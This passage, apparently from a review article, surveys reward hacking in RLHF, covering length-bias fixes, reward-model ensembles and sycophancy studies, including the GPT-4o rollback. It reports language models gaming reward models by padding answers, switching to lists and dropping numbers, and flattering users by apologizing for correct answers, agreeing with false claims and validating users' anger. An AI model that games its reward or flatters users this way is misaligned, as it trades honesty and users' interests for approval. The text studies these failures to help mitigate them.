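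Length fell sharply at each of three values of β. With GPT-4 as judge, win rates rose a little on the dialogues and fell a little on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Models trained with the length term and a small β wrote answers as long as those of plain DPO with a large β, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. They also had a higher KL divergence from the starting model, so a model can be optimized hard without getting wordier. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another change to DPO made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance, especially on reasoning.

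### Curves, bins and rewritten answers

A fixed penalty per token assumes that each extra token earns the same undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. If the bias adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.01 per token is right for answers of up to 100 tokens but deducts 2.0 too much from a 300-token answer.

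Zhao and colleagues removed the bias by alternating between two steps. First, the small network updates its curve to follow the reward model's current scores. Then the reward model trains on the usual comparisons plus a penalty for any correlation with the curve. They tested the resulting reward model with best-of-8 and with DPO on preference pairs it had relabeled. Using it instead of an ordinary reward model for DPO shortened a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. Scores on two other benchmarks also improved slightly.

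Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sorted answers into length bins and penalized any difference between the distributions of scores in different bins:

loss = (usual Bradley-Terry loss) + λ × (sum over pairs of bins of the MMD between their scores)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. Requiring the distribution of rewards to be the same at every length is stricter than requiring zero correlation, because a reward that rises and then falls with length can have zero correlation with it. In the paper's plots, models with the MMD penalty won more often at a given length than models with a plain length penalty, and a larger λ made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

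Another approach changes the data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 50,000 answer pairs. Some rewrites changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, and others kept the length but made the content worse. They labeled a pair length-biased if more than half of the length rewrites reversed a reward model's choice between the two answers. This was true of 47% of pairs, although they had selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They then trained reward models on the reversed pairs and on the rewrites with worse content.

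The resulting language model wrote answers about 45% shorter than standard RLHF's and roughly doubled the length-controlled win rate, from 19% to 37%. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing. The corrected labels are a reward model's own choices between answers of matched length, so the method fixes that model's length bias but keeps its other errors.

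Both groups reran ODIN as a baseline. In Zhao and colleagues' best-of-8 test, ODIN beat the ordinary reward model, with a length-controlled win rate of 71.4% against 68.3%. In Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning test on a 3-billion-parameter model, ODIN halved the length of the answers and cut the plain win rate from 26% to 11%, below the starting model's. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but these conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about any fix that only its inventors have tested.

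### What the four tests find

The table applies the four tests to each fix, using only evidence from that fix's authors. The first row comes from *A Long Way to Go*.

| Fix | Do answers shorten? | Does quality hold? | Stronger optimization? | Other habits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | In one of three settings | No, 44% against standard RLHF | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two reward models (Shen) | Yes, by 15% | Yes, with a few human judgments | Length stayed stable through one run | Not tested |
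| ODIN | Yes | Yes, higher scores at equal length | Many settings, two algorithms | Not tested |
| Length term in DPO (Park) | Yes | Yes, no significant change | Three values of β | Not tested |
| Fitted curve (Zhao) | Yes, by up to a third | Yes, on three benchmarks | One value each of n and β | Not tested |
| Length bins (Wang, Zhao) | Yes, in plots | Yes, in plots | Several training settings | Other biases, in separate experiments |
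| Rewritten answers (Kim) | Yes, by 45% | Yes, higher win rates | One setting | Not tested |

The later fixes all pass the first two tests, though the evidence for quality comes mostly from automated judges. The evidence in the third column is weaker. These researchers covered a range of optimization strengths by varying β or the training settings, but none of them measured quality up to its peak and past it, as Gao and colleagues had done.

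Few of these studies tested whether removing length bias leads a model to exploit a different bias. *ODIN* uses length to measure reward gaming, so a model that stopped padding its answers and started adding bulleted lists would appear to be fixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to flattery and other biases, but they built a separate reward model for each, so their results can't show whether suppressing one bias strengthens another. Kim and colleagues' rewrites included changes of format as well as length, which might limit a switch to formatting, but they didn't check.

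### When longer is better

All these fixes treat at least some of the reward for length as an error. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate goal, since longer answers can contain more information. Zhao and colleagues question whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. They point out that people usually rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers.

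The main reply is that any value in a longer answer comes from what the extra words say, and a reward model can score that without counting words. The best evidence is that several fixes produced answers that were both shorter and better liked. In Zhao and colleagues' DPO test, the win rate, uncorrected for length, rose from 61.7% to 67.3% while the answers shrank by a third. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the win rate rising from 28% to 33%. GPT-4 is known to favor longer answers, which should have worked against both results.

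That shows the models had been padding, but not that the right correlation is zero. Zhao and colleagues split their test comparisons by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Their fix raised the reward model's accuracy from 57% to 66% where the shorter answer won, and lowered it from 81% to 74% where the longer one won. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. They argue that the lost accuracy came from a shortcut, and much of it probably did. But some of the longer answers must have won because they were more complete, and the labels don't record which ones did.

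How much a longer answer helps depends on the question, but a fixed penalty per token or a target of zero correlation between length and reward doesn't account for this. Zhao and colleagues mention one 2025 method that adjusts the correction to each prompt. Without such an adjustment, engineers who remove a preference for long answers risk creating a preference for short ones, and researchers have since found reward models that penalize length.

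## 2023–2024: ensembles of reward models

Each length fix targets a bias that engineers had already noticed. In 2023 researchers began testing a broader defense on language models, the reward ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the scores are combined. If the reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will score poorly with the others, and engineers don't have to identify the mistake.

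### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Optimization makes a reward model's random errors more harmful than you would expect from its accuracy. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-64 picks the answer with the largest positive error, so its score overstates its quality by about 2.3 on average. If five reward models make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the overstatement to about 1.0.

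Errors that the reward models share don't cancel. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, and each model's error has variance σ², the average of k models has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5 and five models, the standard deviation is 0.77 and the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.8. Each extra model helps less, and the standard deviation never falls below 0.71 however many are added. The value of an ensemble therefore depends mostly on how different its members' mistakes are. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who got negative results from reward ensembles and suspected the cause was that all the members came from a single pretrained model.

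### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. The median ignores one or two extreme scores, and the minimum trusts only the harshest model. A fourth rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, so that an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the variance instead:

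R(x, y) = mean − λ × variance

Here λ sets the price of disagreement. Their best results with best-of-n came at λ = 0.5.

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the boiling-point question. An off-topic answer gets 2, −1, −1, 0 and 0. The padded answer gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Every model scores the short answer 0.2 below the padded one, giving the padded answer the same undeserved lead as in the earlier example.

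| Rule | Off-topic | Padded | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model alone | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.10 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The first reward model alone would pick the off-topic answer, but none of the combinations would. All five models give padding the same mistaken bonus, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't reduce it. The padded answer therefore beats the short one by 0.20 under every rule, as it would with one reward model.

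The choice of rule matters more when the alternatives are poor. If the only other answer were a vague one that every model scored at −0.3, the mean and the median would keep the off-topic answer, while the other three rules would reject it.

Some of these rules also need a change to reward model training, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. If one reward model scored two answers 1 and 0 and another scored them 11 and 10, the minimum would come from the first model for both answers, and the second would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero, which puts all the models on a common scale.

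### A favorable result in simulation

Coste and colleagues, at Cambridge and University College London, rebuilt Gao and colleagues' simulation with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labelers, and the language model being optimized had 1.4 billion parameters. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data.

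Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same 46,000 comparisons with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

The experiments ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% above the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% above it with noisy labels (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance led to no overoptimization in this range, but averaging the rewards did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

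Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which significantly lowered its gold score. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

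The disagreement among the five reward models explains part of this success. With noisy labels and the mean score as the reward, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during training, so the language model was drifting toward answers that some of the reward models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The gold score captures only part of an answer's quality, though, as the paper's sample answers illustrate. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained on a single reward model repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The one trained on the minimum of five scores avoided the repetition, but it placed the airport 43 miles away, about three times the real distance, and went on to describe the baggage claim, the currency exchange and nearby attractions.

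### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google ran the larger test and used human preference data. They suspected that a shared pretrained model makes reward models too similar, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 per task and size.

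The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as an assistant in dialogues from Anthropic's data, and summarizing news. For the news task, the reward came from models trained to judge whether one text supports another, so it measured factual consistency rather than preference.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different summaries in best-of-n selection. Given the same 16 candidates, two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same winner 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40% of the time. With 64 candidates, agreement fell to 43% for models from the same run and 26% for models from different runs.

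The researchers therefore compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a finetune ensemble all come from one pretraining run, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, while those of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different run. The table gives results for best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, using the mean of the members' scores. A win means that a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model.

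| Size of each reward model | Average single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped at every size, and variety in pretraining roughly doubled the benefit, but increasing model size helped more. On this task, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did no better than a single 3-billion-parameter model. On the dialogues, the ensemble beat the single model, 79.2% to 77.9%. Pretrain ensembles also take a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining run.

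The differences between the rules were small. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally the weakest. The minimum and the standard deviation penalty came out slightly ahead only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries.

Reinforcement learning moved the language models much further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and it exposed the ensembles' limits. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries as the KL penalty weakens.

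| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Finetune ensemble, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pretrain ensemble, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Single, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

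With 770-million-parameter reward models, quality had started to fall at the weakest penalty for the single model and the finetune ensemble, but was still rising for the pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, it fell for all three. With 3 billion parameters, it rose for all three, and the two kinds of ensemble ended at about the same quality. These results suggest that an ensemble lets optimization go further before quality peaks, much as a larger reward model or more data does.

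Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a second judge and confirmed that ensembles beat single reward models. With this judge, they saw more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the models moved further from their starting point, so the scores above may be too high.

### Habits that every member rewarded

The researchers then read the trained models' answers, looking for ways they differed sharply from both the starting model's answers and the preference data. They found five such differences and tracked them through training with 770-million-parameter reward models. The pretrain ensemble prevented none of them.

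- On the dialogues, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%.
- On Reddit posts, summaries doubled in length. The longest passage copied word for word from the post doubled too.
- On news articles, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

About 8% of the preferred answers in the preference data were lists, and so were about 8% of the rejected ones, so the labels showed no preference for lists that an engineer could have corrected. Yet when the researchers trained a language model on each of the ensemble's five reward models separately, three of the five resulting models gave lists in about half of their answers. A language model trained on the whole ensemble did the same.

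Dropping the numbers is a sensible response to a factuality reward, since a summary with fewer specifics has fewer that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models favored the simple strategy of writing little, which would explain why ensembles helped only slightly on this task.

Their general explanation is that preference training moves the language model's answers far from the reward models' training data, where all the members of an ensemble can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Earlier research had found that ensembles flag borderline cases well but underestimate their uncertainty about inputs unlike any they were trained on.

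A small example shows how this defeats the penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five reward models have learned to add 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010 and 0.010 to the score for each extra token. For an answer 100 tokens longer than another, this gives the padded answer's scores from the first table, and the mean minus the standard deviation is 0.94. For an answer 1,000 tokens longer, it is 9.4. The bonus and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to length, so this rule always favors the longer answer. A variance penalty grows with the square of the length and would eventually outweigh the bonus, but at λ = 0.5 it does so only after 50,000 extra tokens.

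Chance errors in the labels are another source of agreement among ensemble members. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) trace some reward gaming to answers that appear only rarely in the preference data. If a poor answer deserves a score 1.0 below a good one, it has a 27% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model. If the poor answer appears in only that comparison and wins by chance, the data make it look better than the good one. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same data learns from the same misleading label.

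### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a conservative rule practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but have no effect on some kinds. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, since both found that ensembles beat single reward models and both also needed a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

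The main difference is what could count as an error. In the simulation, a proxy could go wrong because it was small, some labels were flipped, or training involved randomness. These errors tend to vary between training runs, so an ensemble can average them out. A bias in the gold reward model itself could not count as an error, as in Gao and colleagues' simulation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and, more importantly, directly measured the length of outputs and their use of lists and numbers. Their ensembles looked good by win rate but did poorly on these measures.

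Eisenstein and colleagues also optimized harder, training each language model for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving. Coste and colleagues tracked scores during shorter runs. Eisenstein and colleagues object that, at any given distance from the starting model, a shorter run may not yet have found the answers that the reward models score highest, so it may understate how far the reward models can be exploited. The 10,000-step extension only partly addresses this objection.

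The studies also reached different conclusions about taking the minimum score, probably because of noise. Coste and colleagues used tiny reward models and flipped a quarter of the labels, which makes individual members erratic, so cautious rules help more. Eisenstein and colleagues saw an advantage for cautious rules only with their smallest reward models. Larger members are steadier, and most of their remaining error is shared, so no rule for combining their scores removes it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide for engineers training on human preferences.

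### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model to score an answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights to make one reward model. Averaging works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. In the paper's tests, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the average member.

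The Google DeepMind team varied the reward models by changing the learning rate, the order of the data and the checkpoint from which each model started. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a large language model instead of people.

A separate, larger reward model scored quality during reinforcement learning. Its scores rose and then collapsed when training used a single reward model or the average score of two. Using six averaged models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. A language model trained on the averaged reward won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model.

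That figure is less impressive for two reasons. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training data, so any bias it had would count as quality. The score-averaging ensemble also never had more than two members, to limit computation, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging the weights of six models beats averaging their scores. Averaging weights did beat averaging scores when each method used two models.

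Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage of averaging weights over averaging scores with a simplified two-layer reward model, in which the first layer detects features of an answer and the second turns them into a score. If each training run learns to use a certain feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights multiplies the feature by p in each layer, so its strength is p². A feature that one run in five learns has a strength of 0.2 when the scores are averaged and 0.04 when the weights are. This fits their test with 25% of the labels flipped, in which the weight-averaged model memorized fewer wrong labels and did better on new kinds of summaries, though by less than one percentage point.

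The method is limited because, under the same formula, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full strength either way. Ramé and colleagues trust features that all runs learn, by analogy with research on features that stay predictive across different kinds of data. But their runs all learned from the same preference data, and a preference for length or lists that every run acquires would pass this test as easily as a preference for accuracy. Montti, writing in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes the researchers' admission that the method doesn't remove all "biases inherent in the preference data."

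### Cheaper ensembles

Other researchers reduced the computation by having the members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one reward model with three output layers, each giving its own score. In a simulation with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, and it needed one pass through the data while each separate model needed three. The three output layers read the same internal features, so the design has very little variety. Its similar gold scores suggest that separate models with the same pretraining don't offer much more.

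LoRA ensembles fall between these extremes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added parameters, so each ensemble member takes little storage. Fu and Xue (2026) report in *UMM-RM* that a 2024 comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward gaming than ensembles whose members differ only in the output layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that LoRA ensembles and weight averaging have only varied the finetuning, while their own results favored varying the pretraining.

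Fu and Xue propose a merged mixture of experts, first published in late 2025. They make eight copies of certain layers of a language model, called "experts." One shared expert processes every input, and a router activates some of the other seven depending on the text. After training on preference data, they merge the eight into one ordinary reward model by a weighted average, with a fixed 75% of the weight on the shared expert. The merged model scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds and trained in about two hours, compared with 1,544 milliseconds and about four hours for an ensemble of four reward models.

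In simulated training of a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, the best merged versions generally kept higher gold scores than the score-averaging ensembles and a weight-averaged model, though their scores still fell after the peak. With GPT-4.1 nano as judge, the strongest version beat the mean-score ensemble in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6%, and tied in the rest. The version with fewer active experts lost more often than it won.

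These gains start from a low base. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. The ensembles managed about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. Fu and Xue note that earlier ensembles remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases, but their own experts begin as identical copies and learn from the same comparisons. They measured gold scores and win rates, not habits such as long answers or lists.

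## 2022–2026: flattery and the attempts to fix it with better data

An engineer can count an answer's tokens, then penalize length or balance the training data for it. Flattery can't be counted this way, because the same praise can be accurate for one essay and false for another. Later re-tests also found that flattery in reward models is hard to remove with linear corrections and is coupled with length. Engineers have therefore worked mostly on the data, changing which examples a model learns from and whose approval counts as a preference.

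### The first measurements

Researchers usually use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with, praising or giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy. Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic built the first widely used tests for it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each prompt begins with a short biography in which an invented user states views on politics, philosophy or language research. It then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which fits those views. A model that ignored the biography would pick that answer about half the time. Perez and colleagues found that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user more often.

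Later papers give conflicting accounts of what the same study found about RLHF. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one passage that RLHF increased sycophancy and in another that RLHF failed to reduce it and sometimes increased it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF neither added to it nor removed it. In all of these accounts, large models already agreed with users before preference training began.

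Few real users introduce themselves with a list of beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran four tests, meant to be more realistic, on five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

- The user asks for comments on a math solution, an argument or a poem, and mentions liking or disliking it.
- The assistant answers a factual question, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
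- The user adds a tentative guess to a question.
- The user asks for an analysis of a famous poem and names the wrong poet.

The assistants flattered users in all four tests. They gave a text warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it and harsher feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 apologized for a mistake it hadn't made. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologized and switched to India when the user expressed doubt. A wrong guess from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 losing the most and GPT-4 the least. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" discussed it as Sylvia Plath's work if the user attributed it to her.

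### What labelers and reward models preferred

To find out whether human preferences cause flattery, Sharma and colleagues examined the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 traits, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these traits correctly predicted the labelers' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

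No single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the traits with the largest effects, but truthfulness also helped. Suppose matching adds the full 6 points, so a flattering answer wins 56% of comparisons in which the answers are otherwise equal. Optimization would amplify this preference, as it does with padding. At β = 0.1, a model that starts out flattering half the time would end up flattering 92% of the time. If the flattering answer is false, however, labelers' preference for truth counts against it, and the result depends on which preference is stronger for that question.

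This may be why optimization had mixed effects. The researchers ran best-of-n, with n up to 32, against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As n rose, the chosen answers less often followed users' guesses or misattributed poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and misattributed poems both became more common. The habits were present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

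They also tried inserting an exchange before each dialogue in the reward model's input, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n sampling against the reward model consistently produced less flattery with this exchange than without it, so the model could recognize flattery better than its ordinary scores reflected.

To compare truth and flattery directly, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. To make the persuasive reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

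The Claude 2 reward model scored the flattering reply above the brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no details, so a preference for more detailed answers could explain part of that figure. The model usually scored corrections with explanations above flattering replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually picked the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

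In a last test, a model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model chose one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were flattering. A judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen flattering replies for about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a flattering reply above an available truthful one.

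The crowdworkers in this experiment did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Sharma and colleagues expected them to judge more reliably than users who did, so users' ratings of responses in their own conversations are riskier preference data.

### Synthetic examples that separate truth from opinion

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reduce flattery with training examples. They first reran the 2022 tests on Google's PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, and on Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate good responses to written instructions. Although it uses no preference comparisons, it made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often on average. Increasing the size from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0%.

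The researchers then wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every model but the smallest rejected nearly all of them when asked for an opinion. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

Wei and colleagues built their fix from 17 public text-classification datasets. They turned each labeled example into a claim that is clearly true or false, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They put each claim in a fixed template where the user, an invented linguistics professor, agrees or disagrees with it at random, and they based the target response only on whether the claim is true. Across thousands of examples, the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer, so a model gains nothing by relying on it.

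This works only if the model knows which claims are true. Otherwise the target responses look random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers therefore asked each model about 100,000 claims with the opinions removed and discarded those it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums without this filter, but its accuracy was close to perfect with it.

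They mixed five parts of this data with one part of the original instruction data and trained for 1,000 steps, which took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. On the opinion questions, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models went back to rejecting the false sums whether or not the user endorsed them, although the new examples contained no arithmetic. Scores on two general benchmarks did not fall.

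The fix failed on the smallest model, which began agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing and so learned little about truth from its training examples. On opinion questions, the reductions in flattery were modest compared with the 26.0% increase from instruction tuning. The training examples also closely resembled the tests, using the same prompt format and kind of biography, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect would carry over to other formats.

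The researchers did not check for overcorrection on arithmetic. All the sums in the test were false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everyone would have scored 100%. They had wanted to include true sums, but the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize them as true even without a user's opinion.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

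The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains with several weighted reward signals. It initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

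An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change of weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall, and at β = 0.1 a model that initially gave each reply half the time would give the flattering one 20% of the time. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher, and its share rises to 55%. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

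OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The trial could not have been an independent check, because it used the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgment did not depend on whether the model had pleased them as customers, and OpenAI overruled them.

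OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

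In the two posts, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback and to steer training and system prompts explicitly away from flattery. It said it was adding flattery tests to its release process and would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and to publish the known limitations of each update.

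These changes mostly concern detection. The company solved the immediate problem by returning to an older model, so it is still unclear whether a well-balanced reward that includes user ratings can avoid flattery. Neither post gives a rate of flattery before or after the rollback.

### Flattery in later models

Measurements by outside researchers show that the habit persisted in models from late 2025 and early 2026, though to very different degrees. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured it without needing to know the right answer. They ask a model the same question twice, once with a remark that favors one answer and once with a remark against it, and compare how often the model gives that answer:

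S = log₁₀ [(P(answer | remark for it) + τ) / (P(answer | remark against it) + τ)]

The constant τ is 10⁻⁶ and prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes 60% of the time when the user leans toward yes and 30% when the user leans toward no, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model scores 0 if the remarks don't change how often it answers yes. The remarks contain no evidence, only phrases such as "it is probably the case", so any change in the answers is a response to the user's stance.

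The researchers tested six models on 500 questions from each of three sources. In one set, the models judge whether a Reddit poster behaved badly. In another, they choose the better of two answers, and the third contains debate questions. The table gives the highest and lowest average scores.

| Task | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit disputes | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
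| Choosing the better answer | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
| Debate questions | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

A score of 0.52 means that the remark makes an answer about 3.3 times as likely, and 0.13 means about 1.3 times. Mistral's average of 1.35 needs more caution because one of the twelve phrasings scored 5.97. A score that high is possible only if the model never gave the answer when the remark opposed it, which leaves τ as the whole denominator. If the twelve phrasings count equally, that one contributes about 0.5 to the average.

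Scores mostly rose with the certainty of the remark. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" moved the models most reliably, while questions tended to move them least. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite a 2026 study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues that found much less flattery when users asked questions than when they made statements.

Reasoning models show a related weakness in mathematics. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) includes a test with problems that contradict themselves. A simple example would be a problem in which Ann has three more apples than Ben and Ben has two more than Ann. The model should point out the contradiction instead of flattering the user by producing a number. GPT 5.2 at its high reasoning setting went along with the false problem 36.03% of the time, or 70.24% counting only problems the model was competent to handle.

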